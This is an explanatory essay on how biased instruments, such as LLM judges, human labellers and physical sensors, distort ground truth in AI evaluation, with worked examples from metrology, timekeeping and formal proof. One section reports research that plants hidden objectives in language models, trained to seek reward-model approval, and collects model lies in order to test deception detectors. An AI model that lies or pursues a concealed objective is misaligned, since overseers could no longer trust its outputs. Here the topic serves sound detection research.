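# Ground truth for evaluating AI when the evaluator's own instruments are biased

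## What ground truth is, and how a biased instrument distorts it

In AI evaluation, ground truth is the set of answers that the evaluator treats as correct. To measure how well a program finds tumours in scans, a hospital can compare the program's findings with pathologists' diagnoses from tissue samples. To measure how often its chatbot answers correctly, a company can have people or a second language model grade a sample of the answers. In both cases, the accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of those diagnoses or grades.

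The second source makes mistakes too. Pathologists miss some tumours, and people who grade answers may go easy on a fluent one. When such mistakes lean in one direction, collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove them. This raises the question of whether anyone can define and learn the correct answers independently of the errors of the instruments that supply them. An instrument here is anything that produces a reading about a case, such as a physical sensor, a classifier, a human rater, or a judge (a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems).

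### Where the term came from

The term "ground truth" came to computing from aerial reconnaissance. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces it to papers in the CIA's archive from the first weeks of 1964. One, dated 15 January, uses the term without explanation. In another, from 10 February, it covers hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, photographs and descriptions of the targets, and airport logs. A third, from 20 February, defines it in a footnote as finding out the actual state of the Earth's surface in support of airborne sensors. Civilian remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, then adopted the term. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first example from that field dates from 1965. Woodhouse counted about 6,100 remote-sensing articles since then with the phrase in the title, abstract or keywords,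 and more than 27,000 in other disciplines, mostly computer science and engineering.

Williams (1972), in *Thermography*, a short US Geological Survey note on terminology, called the term "ground truth" "simplistic, meaningless, and misleading" because it implies that an interpreter need only look at a thing on the ground to learn the truth about it. Williams preferred the term "field observations".

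Woodhouse objects that what people call ground truth is an accepted reference value, a reading from a method they assume is less uncertain than the one under test. That assumption can be wrong, as Woodhouse shows with an example from Greenland. Ryan and colleagues compared satellite readings of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, with readings from automatic weather stations. Each station's sensor covered a patch of ground at most 21 metres across, while each satellite pixel was 463 metres on a side, about 600 times the area. Drone flights showed that the surface varied too much within a pixel for the small patch to represent the whole, and the stations overstated the pixel's albedo by up to 10%. The stations' sensors were working properly, measuring their own patches to within 5%, but researchers who treated the stations as ground truth had often attributed the discrepancy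 to satellite bias.

### Measurands, readings and errors

Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for what went wrong in Greenland. OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which eight international scientific and standards bodies prepared together, defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". The word "intended" matters because the measurand can differ from what the instrument measures. If an engineer wants a steel rod's length at 20 °C but the rod is at 23 °C, the measurand is its length at 20 °C, and even a perfect reading of the warm rod needs a correction. In Greenland the measurand was the albedo of the pixel.

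The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as digits on a display or a mark on a questionnaire, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object being measured. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings. When a judge prints "correct", that output is an indication, and concluding that the answer is correct requires the same kinds of assumptions.

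Error is the measured value minus a reference value, and OIML allows for two kinds of reference that are easy to confuse. One can calculate the error against a standard with negligible uncertainty or a value fixed by agreement, but not against the true value, which is "in practice, unknowable". People who evaluate AI systems usually calculate the first kind of error and talk as if it were the second. The readings or labels they measure against are the reference standard. In medicine, the best available standard is called the gold standard, a name that tends to suggest it has no errors of its own.

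Random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next, so averaging many readings reduces it. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. If a kitchen scale reads 20 grams heavy every time, averaging a hundred weighings gives a precise result that is still 20 grams too high. OIML uses "bias" to mean an estimate of the systematic error, but most writers on AI use it for the error itself.

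Calibration corrects a known systematic error in two steps. The first is to compare the instrument's readings with the values that standards supply and learn how the two relate. The second is to use that relation to turn new readings into results. OIML notes that people often mistake the first step for the whole process. In AI evaluation, the first step uses a calibration set, which consists of cases that have both a trusted label and the instrument's reading.

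Borrowing these terms raises a problem, because the 2012 vocabulary says that measurement "does not apply to nominal properties", which have a label but no magnitude, like the colour of a paint sample. "Malignant" and "correct" are also labels. Nobody can subtract "correct" from "incorrect" to get an error, but one can count how often an instrument gives the wrong label. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), from the joint committee that maintains the vocabulary, record a decision to have its member organisations vote on a fourth edition that treats labels more fully.

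### A judge that turns 60% into 66%

In a hypothetical example, a system has produced 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, so the true rate, θ, is 60%. The evaluator does not know this and has a judge grade the answers. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers (its sensitivity, q1 = 0.9) and rejects 70% of the wrong ones (its specificity, q0 = 0.7). These rates come from an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

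| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| All answers | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row and reports a raw rate, p, of 66%. This is six points too high, even though the judge was right about 820 of the 1,000 answers.

The general relation takes one line. Correct answers pass at the rate q1 and wrong ones at the rate 1 − q0, so

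p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)·(1 − θ) = (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0).

With the numbers above, that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.66. The quantity in the first bracket, q1 + q0 − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect instrument and 0.6 for this judge. A judge that passes everything has q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, so its J is 0 and it reports 100% for every system.

J is also the factor by which the judge shrinks every real difference between systems. If developers raise a system's true score from 50% to 60%, its measured score under this judge rises from 60% to 66%, a gain of six points instead of ten.

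The raw rate can also be too low. Lee and colleagues calculate where the bias changes direction, which for these error rates is at a true rate of 75%. A poor system with a true rate of 20% gets a reported 42%, while an excellent one at 90% gets 84%. At exactly 75%, the reported rate is correct because the 75 answers the judge wrongly rejects are offset by the 75 it wrongly passes. Knowing that a judge is lenient is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular score is inflated, because that also depends on the true rate, which the evaluator is trying to find.

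More data would not correct the bias. If the 1,000 answers are a random sample of what the system produces, the margin of sampling error is about three points either side of 66%, and the true figure already lies outside that range. With a million answers, the margin falls to about a tenth of a point, but the estimate stays around 66%, so the evaluator becomes extremely confident in a wrong figure.

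The judge could also grade each answer many times, but whether this works depends on why it errs. If each verdict were an independent draw with these error rates, the majority of a hundred verdicts would nearly always be right, since both rates are below one half. But a judge that passes certain wrong answers because they are well written is systematically biased, and it will pass the same ones again.

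### The regress

An evaluator who knew q1 and q0 could undo the distortion by solving the equation above for θ. But q1 is the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes, so measuring it requires already knowing which answers are correct.

The usual solution is to ask people. Lee and colleagues estimate both rates from a calibration set with human labels. In a footnote, they say they "treat human evaluation as the ground truth", assuming that people agree or that some protocol settles their disagreements. This is reasonable for a paper about statistical method, but it leaves open whether the human labels are correct, and the running example shows what happens if they are wrong.

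Suppose a human labeller grades all 1,000 answers and makes one kind of mistake, missing a plausible slip in 40 of the wrong answers. The judge misses the same 40. The labeller therefore records 640 correct answers and 360 wrong ones. Against these labels, the judge rejects 280 of 360 wrong answers, so its specificity appears to be 0.78 when it is really 0.70, and its sensitivity appears to be 0.91. An evaluator who corrects the raw 66% with these rates gets 64%, which matches the labeller's figure but is four points above the true 60%. The evaluator cannot detect this remaining error from the calibration set.

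One could check the labeller against a panel of experts. Then someone must check the experts.

Physical measurement has the same structure, which OIML calls a calibration hierarchy. Each calibration depends on the outcome of the one before, and uncertainty necessarily grows at every step. In physics, the sequence can start from a procedure that needs no standard of the same kind. For example, a laboratory can find the volume of water that a pipette delivers without using another measure of volume, by weighing the water, noting its temperature and calculating the volume from its density. The laboratory still depends on instruments, since the balance needs calibrating too, but these have different faults. Some AI tasks allow a comparable procedure, as when a program can check a piece of arithmetic. There is no such procedure for grading an essay or a medical explanation, so the sequence tends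 to start with whichever people the evaluator decided to trust.

Even in physics, investigators had to start without a trusted thermometer. They had to choose among fluids that expand differently with heat, and the choice affected which temperature intervals counted as equal. They could not use the theory of heat to pick the most accurate fluid, because they needed a thermometer to apply the theory to particular objects. Philosophers call this circularity the "problem of coordination" or the "problem of nomic measurement" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

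### Three kinds of measurand

How serious the regress is depends on what the labels are about.

Some measurands do not depend on observers. A patient either has a tumour or does not, and the distance between two towns is the same whoever measures it and however badly. Despite the objections to "ground truth", Woodhouse allows the term for roughly this sort of case, such as whether a field contains wheat, which someone can check by walking up and looking. The regress here is a problem about knowledge, because the fact exists but is difficult to establish with faulty instruments.

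Other measurands exist by convention. A wristwatch can be slow relative to an official time scale, but the scale itself exists because institutions agreed on it. OIML's examples include the standard acceleration of free fall, which is set by agreement at 9.80665 metres per second squared. A laboratory can measure its local gravity, but the standard value isn't something to be discovered, so the regress stops at the agreement.

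Offensiveness and helpfulness are observer-relative properties. A remark is offensive only in relation to people who take or would take offence, and an answer is helpful only to someone who wants help. Philosophers dispute whether any single label is correct when raters disagree about these properties.

Real datasets often mix the three. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) collects examples to support its thesis that people construct every ground truth. One is a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and no record survives of which ones. The label therefore depends partly on whether the mushroom poisons people and partly on a cautious convention, and a classifier that correctly calls one of the unknown mushrooms edible is marked wrong.

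Another of their cases is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. A crater counted as "fresh" only if the archive held a picture of the same spot from before the impact, so a recent crater on ground that no spacecraft had photographed earlier was left out. In a third case, researchers sorted Martian terrain into 14 types and their classifier reached 74% accuracy. When they merged the types into 5, it reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues are right that human choices shaped all of these labels, but that doesn't mean the choices shaped the facts being labelled. Each crater formed on a particular day, whether or not a spacecraft had photographed the spot beforehand.

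There are four current views on how an evaluator should understand a reference standard, and a person can hold one for labelling tumours and another for labelling insults. Realists hold that a true value exists regardless of what anyone measures, and that bias is the distance from it. Conventionalists, and the stricter operationalists, hold that an agreed procedure settles what counts as true, so error is departure from that procedure. Coherentists judge accuracy by whether instruments that err in different ways agree, and treat no single instrument as the foundation. The fourth view is that some labels have no single right answer, and that part of what evaluators call error is a real difference between the people who judge.

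## The view that there is a true value and bias is the distance from it

A realist holds that 600 of the 1,000 answers in the running example are correct whether or not anyone grades them. On this view, a judge that reports 66% has a bias of six percentage points, because its figure is that far above the true value of 60%.

Metrologists call the classical form of this view the Error Approach. OIML describes the aim of measurement under this approach as getting as close as possible to a single true value, with the remaining gap made up of random and systematic error. Its followers assume they can always distinguish the two kinds of error, but they have no rule for adding them together, so they usually state only an upper limit on the total. The 2012 vocabulary also covers a newer approach, which reports a range of reasonable values, but its editors kept the term "true value". JCGM's *[VIM3]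 2.11 true quantity value*, an annotated entry from that vocabulary, defines it as the value consistent with the definition of the quantity.

The main argument for the view is that people cannot talk about error without it. Realists quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that if quantities had no real values apart from the procedure chosen for measuring them, it would be hard to explain what scientists mean by "accuracy" or why they work to improve it. When the labeller and the judge in the earlier example miss the same 40 slips, comparing their answers will not reveal the mistakes. Anyone who says that both are mistaken has to appeal to whether those answers are in fact correct.

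Realists add that newer procedures tend to be more accurate than older ones, which would be odd if the choice of procedure were mere convention. This argument is weaker, because a conventionalist can describe the same history as people adopting procedures that give steadier results. The argument from shared mistakes is also limited, because it shows what evaluators commit themselves to when they call a judge biased but can't show that every label they use corresponds to a true value.

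### Validity as a claim about causes

Psychologists have long had this problem, since they cannot measure anxiety directly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a realist test of whether a questionnaire measures what its makers intend. The attribute must exist, and variation in it must cause variation in the scores. They contrasted this with the prevailing theory of validity, which focused on correlation and on what scores mean.

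A judge's verdicts can correlate with correctness without being caused by it. Suppose a judge favours long answers and, in one sample, the correct answers happen to be longer. The judge could then match the 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity of the running example. By the causal definition it does not measure correctness, and those rates will drop sharply once a system writes long wrong answers. An evaluator can test for this by taking long correct answers, changing one fact in each to make it wrong, and having the judge grade them again. If the pass rate does not change, the verdicts did not depend on correctness.

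A valid instrument can still be biased. If spoiling correct answers really does lower the judge's pass rate from 90% to 30%, then the judge responds to correctness, and Youden's J of 0.6 is the size of that response. But when 60% of the answers in a set are correct, the judge will still report a pass rate of 66%.

Tumours easily meet the requirement that the attribute exist. It is much less clear that "helpfulness" names a single attribute that could cause anything, and if it doesn't, no judge can be a valid measure of it in this sense.

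### Chains of calibration

Even if there is a true value, an evaluator needs a way to reach it. Metrologists rely on traceability for this. According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, a measurement result is traceable if it can be related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which contributes to the uncertainty.

For example, a shop checks its scale against a laboratory's weights, which the laboratory has checked against a national standard. When the uncertainties are independent, metrologists combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the national standard contributes 1 milligram, the laboratory's comparison 3 and the shop's 10, the shop's result has an uncertainty of √(1 + 9 + 100), or about 10.5 milligrams, nearly all of it from the shop's own comparison.

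A chain must also have an end point. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) lists the permitted ones, which include the definition of a unit and the certified value of a reference material. A reference material is a sample, such as a bottle of blood serum, in which a specialist laboratory has established the amount of a particular substance.

AI evaluators rarely have anything like this. A company may check its judge against paid raters and the raters against a few experts, without stating an uncertainty at either step. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) finds that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology".

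Better documentation would help only up to a point. JCGM notes that traceability does not guarantee that there are no mistakes, and the sum of squares covers only the uncertainties that someone thought to estimate. An error that the judge and the labeller share is left out. If the expert at the top of a chain is lenient, everyone calibrated against that expert will be too, so the top of the chain has to be something other than another grader.

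### Cases with an answer known in advance

An evaluator can sometimes know the right answer because of how the case was made. If an engineer takes 100 correct solutions to arithmetic problems and changes a digit in each, all 100 are now wrong, and no expert has to confirm it. If the judge passes 30 of them, its specificity on these cases is 70%.

Even a dataset of opinions can contain a few items with a true value. In WordSim-353, a set of word pairs that researchers long used to test language software, people rated how similar two words are on a scale from 0 to 10. Its makers included the pair "tiger" and "tiger". Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argue in *Metrology for AI* that this is the only pair with a true value, and that treating the raters' average as the truth for the others is not sound metrology. When they repeated the exercise with new raters, the average for "Arafat" and "peace"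 fell from 6.73 to 1.19. A realist could reply that the association had weakened over the years, just as a steel rod changes length when it cools. The "tiger" pair, which serves as a control, cannot settle this because it tests only whether raters understand the top of the scale. Raters disagreed about pairs further down, such as "precedent" and "antecedent", which drew scores from 0 to 9.5.

Other cases with known answers also have gaps. A biopsy gives much firmer evidence of a tumour than a scan does, but doctors mostly take tissue from places that already look suspicious, so biopsies reveal a scanner's false alarms better than its misses. Running a program shows whether it produces the expected outputs, but only on the tests somebody chose.

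### A proof that nobody had to grade

Mathematics is the clearest case. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second without sleep would take more than six months, so no referee's opinion was going to decide whether the proof was correct.

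The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain. They gave four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
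- Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one separately written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Two older checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction that the proof uses.

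Proof checkers are instruments too, and can be faulty. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs found during 2026 in Lean's kernel, the small program that every Lean proof must pass, and in other checkers. The usual safeguard is to run several checkers in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee is relative to set theory, which mathematicians take as given. A confident tone or an elegant layout can lead human graders and language-model judges to accept a false step, but has no effect on a proof checker.

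People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. The code compiles, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No one could prove it in Lean, but someone could easily prove another statement that is true but not the intended one.

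For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is very small. The one-line statement is that, leaving aside the negative even numbers and the point 1, every input where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of one half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit what Alpöge's code proved.

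Other statements are much harder to vet. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

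People therefore have to specify the measurand. Reading one line takes far less work than refereeing 17 million lines, and others can repeat it far more easily. But few evaluators can use this approach, because nobody has a formal statement of, for example, what makes a medical explanation clear.

### Planted lies and natural ones

People who build lie detectors for language models need examples where they already know whether the model is lying. A false statement might be a lie or an honest mistake, and they often can't tell which from the text alone. One solution is to deliberately build the hidden behaviour into a model.

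*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which are programs that grade answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three found the objective. The trainers could easily score the teams because they knew which objective they had planted. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collected lies and honest answers from four models and tested existing detectors on them. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those a reader could not recognize from the transcript.

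But a planted lie may not resemble one that a model comes to tell by itself. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, which must be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. A model that lies because a prompt told it to may be doing something closer to acting. If its trainers taught it to lie, the training may have left traces that would be absent in a model that came to lie by itself. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognising the instruction or the traces, yet be useless for detecting lies that nobody planted.

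Suppose that, in the running example, the evaluator plants 100 errors that are cruder than the system's own, and the judge rejects 90 of them. The evaluator would estimate the judge's specificity at 0.9, although it is only 0.7 on the system's real errors. Even if the evaluator has the correct sensitivity, 0.9, solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 70%. The true rate is 60%, so the correction increases the error from 6 percentage points to 10.

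Planted cases are still useful because a detector that misses them has a demonstrated blind spot. Catching them is weaker evidence that the detector will catch natural cases. That evidence is stronger when the people planting the cases have tried hard to make them resemble natural ones, but they need some natural cases to check whether they succeeded.

### Unknowable values and incomplete definitions

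An evaluator doesn't need to know the exact true value to show that a judge is biased. Someone who can't establish that exactly 600 answers are correct may still be able to show that fewer than 640 are, which is enough to conclude that a judge reporting 660 is too generous. Critics of realism object that it seems pointless to define bias as the distance from a true value when JCGM's vocabulary calls that value "in practice, unknowable". But the reasons JCGM gives are fairly mundane: the model behind a measurement may be wrong, or somebody may have made a mistake. Both are reasons to doubt a result, and neither suggests that there is no true value.

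A deeper objection is that there may be no single value to find. The philosopher Paul Teller (2018), in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, argues that a phrase like "the temperature of this water" does not pick out a single value. The water is slightly warmer in some places than in others, and the theory that gives "temperature" its meaning describes an idealised system that no real glass of water matches. Adding detail to the definition can reduce this ambiguity but never remove it. OIML accepts much of this. Since any definition contains a finite amount of detail, even the most refined measurement leaves a range of values, and this "definitional uncertainty" is the smallest uncertainty a measurement can achieve.

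Realists reply that the slack is often too small to matter. When it is negligible beside the other uncertainties, JCGM allows talk of an "essentially unique" true value. Metrologists disagree about this. In comments on a draft guide published by BIPM (the international bureau of weights and measures), an association of laboratory accreditors asked the drafters to delete that phrase, arguing that hardly any physical quantity has a true value. The drafters kept the term, replying to a related comment that uncertainty is doubt about a true value. *Measurement uncertainty redefined* reports that JCGM held a webinar in July 2025 on a proposal to define uncertainty that way. The proposal suggests that metrologists find it hard to explain what they are uncertain about without mentioning a true value, though it doesn't show that true values exist.

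How far the reply works for AI depends on how many answers the label's definition leaves open. Suppose that 590 of the 1,000 answers are clearly correct, 390 are clearly wrong, and the definition of "correct" leaves 20 open, perhaps because the question was ambiguous. The true rate is then anywhere from 59% to 61%, and the judge's 66% is at least five points too high. Teller's point holds, but it makes no practical difference. Now suppose the answers are essays, with 500 clearly good, 300 clearly bad and 200 open. The range is then 50% to 70%, which includes 66%, so nobody can say whether the judge is too lenient until somebody decides what counts as good in the other 200.

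## The view that an agreed procedure settles what counts as true

Conventionalists start with the decision needed to classify the 200 open essays. Suppose the evaluator decides that a good essay must answer the question in its first paragraph, and 120 of the 200 do. The true rate is then 62%, so the judge's 66% is four points too high. With the same judge and the same essays, a looser rule that admits 180 of the 200 makes the true rate 68%, so the judge's figure is two points too low. Conventionalists think most measurement depends on a choice like this, and that people rarely notice because somebody made it long ago.

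### Bridgman's operations

The strictest version of the view is operationalism, which comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman. His apparatus reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before, and every existing gauge broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had to establish one new measure after another as he broke his own records, which gave him good reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

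Bridgman's main example was length. A surveyor can lay a ruler along a field, but an astronomer finds the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light there and back, and neither method works for a distant star. Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, different methods define different concepts, which should have different names. Scientists may use one name if the methods give the same results wherever both are possible, but he regarded this as a convenience that might fail in a new range.

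This is good advice for AI evaluators. A company can measure helpfulness by asking users to score an answer from 1 to 5, or by asking which of two answers they prefer. Bridgman would say these methods define two different concepts, and would want evidence that both methods rank systems in the same order before anyone called both concepts "helpfulness".

But the view fails as a theory of truth. If "correct" only means "passed by this judge", then 660 of the 1,000 answers in the running example are correct and the judge has no bias. A judge that passes everything also makes no mistakes by this definition. The philosopher Donald Gillies made the general point that if a method defines a concept, nobody can usefully ask whether the method is valid. Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would produce endless concepts of length and temperature, whereas science aims to connect many findings through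 a few concepts.

Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his sentence about meaning went too far when taken out of context. Psychologists who adopted operationalism also came to hold a milder version of it. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding without denying that hunger is a feeling. Later psychologists used such definitions provisionally and changed them when they worked badly. Changing a definition of hunger for that reason only makes sense if "hunger" means something more than the number of hours since the last feeding.

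### Rules that come before measurement

Other conventionalists agree that a choice has to come first, but don't think it fully determines the meaning. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used the example of a measuring rod to show why a choice is needed. To compare two tables in different rooms, someone carries a rod from one to the other and assumes that it stays the same length on the way. They could check it against a second rod, but they would have to carry that one too. If some force stretched everything in the second room equally, no comparison would reveal it.

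As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Reichenbach concluded that the statement "a measuring rod retains its length when transported" is neither true nor false. He called it a coordinative definition, a rule that connects a theoretical term such as "equal length" to something people can do. *Coordination and Measurement* argues that in Reichenbach's early work, such principles were needed to pick out a physical magnitude before anyone could measure it. Ernst Mach had earlier argued that the choice among thermometer fluids was also a convention.

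The argument shows that we need some rule before we can talk about error, but it doesn't show that every rule is equally good, and scientists replace poor conventions with better ones. It also depends on a distortion that affects everything alike, whereas a more careful reader could have found the 40 slips that the labeller and the judge both missed. Calling the labeller's answers a convention would only make the mistake harder to admit.

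### A time scale with no master clock

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is a good example of a standard that people maintain by agreement. BIPM's *Establishment of International Atomic Time and Coordinated Universal Time* describes how the bureau computes it from about 450 atomic clocks at more than 80 timing centres. According to SYRTE (2015), the Paris Observatory's time laboratory, BIPM takes a weighted average of the clocks' data at the end of each month, then corrects the rate of that average using about half a dozen more accurate clocks. The result is International Atomic Time, which is adjusted by leap seconds to give UTC.

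Each laboratory keeps its own running version of UTC. Every month, BIPM's *Circular T* lists how far each version was from the computed scale at five-day intervals, so a laboratory learns its clock's error only afterward.

The error assigned to each clock depends on the procedure used to average them. Suppose clock B is 6 nanoseconds behind clock A, and clock C is 9 behind A. If all three have equal weight, the average is 5 nanoseconds behind A, so A is 5 fast, B is 1 slow and C is 4 slow. If A has half the weight and the others a quarter each, the average is 3.75 behind A, so A is 3.75 fast, B is 2.25 slow and C is 5.25 slow. All three errors have changed, although the clocks still differ from one another by the same amounts.

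A vote can also change the rules. Since 1972, timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds, one whenever UTC came to differ by 0.9 seconds from the time given by the Earth's rotation. 罗 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, that the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted on 15 October 2026 to end this practice from 20 May 2027 and to let the gap grow to as much as 3,600 seconds. It did so because leap seconds disrupt transport, energy and telecommunications systems, and because recent changes in the Earth's rotation had raised the prospect of the first negative leap second, which would be riskier still. The delegates changed what counts as the correct time, so a clock that inserts a leap second in 2028 will be a second wrong, just as a clock that skipped the one in 2016 was.

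They did not vote on how fast the Earth turns, and agreement has a similar limit within the time scale itself. If all 450 clocks ran slightly fast, their average would too, and a strict operationalist would have to accept that average as correct. Timekeepers correct it, because the second is defined without reference to any of their clocks, as the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from an undisturbed caesium-133 atom.

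No laboratory has an undisturbed atom, so scientists estimate how one would behave, as Tal (2023) explains in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. For example, they run a clock with different densities of caesium and calculate what its frequency would have been at zero density. They treat even the best clocks as imperfect. When they calibrate an ordinary clock against one of these, they allow for the better clock's estimated error, which would otherwise carry over to the ordinary clock. People chose the definition, but they still have to find out how far each clock departs from it.

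### An average eye

Light measurement has a human being where timekeeping has an atom. A lamp's power in watts says little about how bright it looks, because eyes respond strongly to green light and hardly at all to violet. In 1924 the International Commission on Illumination, or CIE, combined the results of experiments on many people into a single sensitivity curve, V(λ). It has its peak value of 1 at a wavelength of 555 nanometres, in the green. To get a lamp's output in lumens, an engineer multiplies its power at each wavelength by the curve, adds up the results and multiplies by 683:

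lumens = 683 × Σ P(λ)·V(λ)

One watt of green light at 555 nanometres is therefore 683 lumens, while one watt of violet light at 400 nanometres, where the curve is about 0.0004, is 0.27 lumens.

In 1931 the CIE adopted a procedure for deciding whether two lights have the same colour. It derived three curves from experiments in which 17 people adjusted mixtures of red, green and blue light until they matched a test colour. To apply the procedure, you multiply a light's power at each wavelength by the height of each curve and add up the results, which gives three sums. Two lights officially match if their three sums are equal. The curves describe an imaginary person whom the CIE called the standard observer. Real people differ from the standard observer, so someone can see a difference between two lights that officially match.

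The 1924 curve turned out to be much too low at wavelengths below about 460 nanometres. The American physicist Deane Judd proposed a correction in 1951, and in 1988 the CIE adopted a modified curve based on a later version of it. At 400 nanometres the modified value is 0.0028, seven times the original, which makes the watt of violet light 1.9 lumens. But the CIE kept the old curve as the standard and made the new one a supplement. The correction barely changes the totals for ordinary white lamps, which emit very little of their light at those wavelengths, though it matters more for deep-blue and violet sources. The 1924 curve was also one of the three curves in the 1931 colour system, so replacing it would have meant revising colour specifications as well as light meters and lamp ratings.

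A meter that follows the 1924 curve exactly always measures lumens correctly, because the curve is part of the lumen's definition, but its reading misrepresents how bright a violet lamp looks. Researchers tested people's eyes and found that the curve describes the average eye inaccurately. Strict operationalists have no way to describe that discovery, because for them the curve is all that "brightness" means. A more moderate conventionalist can accept it and still argue that a stable standard with a known fault is more useful than a better one that few instruments follow.

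### Matching the labels

Machine learning has its own version of this view, which Tal calls the label-matching conception of accuracy. Developers set aside labeled test cases and report how often the model's output matches the label. On this conception, a model is 100% accurate if and only if it matches every label. Supporters want reliable labels and representative cases, but once they have those, they need no further knowledge of the subject, such as medicine, to measure accuracy.

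In the running example, the judge was right about 820 of the 1,000 answers. It matches 860 of the labels from the labeller who missed 40 slips, because the 40 mistakes they share count as successes. A judge that made no mistakes would match only 960 labels and score 96%, while one that made the labeller's 40 mistakes and no others would score 100%.

Machine-learning conventions can also outlast the reasons for them, as the 1924 curve did. Högberg and colleagues describe MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that developers have used since the 1990s. Its makers shrank the images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers at the time were limited. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers on the small images, and those classifiers cannot process the originals unless someone shrinks them first.

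They define a ground truth as the outcome of decisions about which sources of knowledge count, who applies the labels and which categories to use. Under that definition, their thesis that people construct every ground truth is hard to dispute.

### Fourteen kinds of terrain or five

The strongest example from Högberg and colleagues is a classifier of Martian terrain that scored 74% with 14 classes and 92% with 5. Barrett, Balme, Woods and colleagues (2020) built it to map possible hazards for a rover, as they report in *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*. They labelled about 1,500 small images by hand, each covering 128 by 128 metres, and trained a neural network on them. Both scores come from the same final run of that network. The higher score came from grouping similar classes together, although Högberg and colleagues describe it as the score of a newly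 trained classifier.

The percentages are averages of "intersection over union", not accuracy in the ordinary sense. For each class, this is the area that both the people and the network gave that label, divided by the area that either gave it. If people mark 100 pixels as boulders, the network marks 100, and 85 are the same, the score is 85/115, or 74%, even though the network found 85% of the pixels that people marked.

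The network mostly confused similar classes, such as smoother and rougher bedrock. Many of these classes blend gradually into one another, so the boundaries between them are partly arbitrary. Once a single class covers all bedrock, confusing two kinds of it no longer counts as a mistake. Barrett and colleagues also inspected sample locations. They judged the network right at 53% of them when they looked at single pixels, at 72% when they considered the landscape as a whole, and at 88% when they also grouped the classes. The same network therefore has five scores, from 53% to 92%, each correct for its own procedure.

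Högberg and colleagues infer that nobody can say which set of classes is "right" without knowing how it will be used. Mission planners choosing a landing site have to decide which distinctions matter and how much accuracy they need. If a rover can cross smooth bedrock but not rough bedrock, the 92% is useless to them because the map it comes from doesn't distinguish the two.

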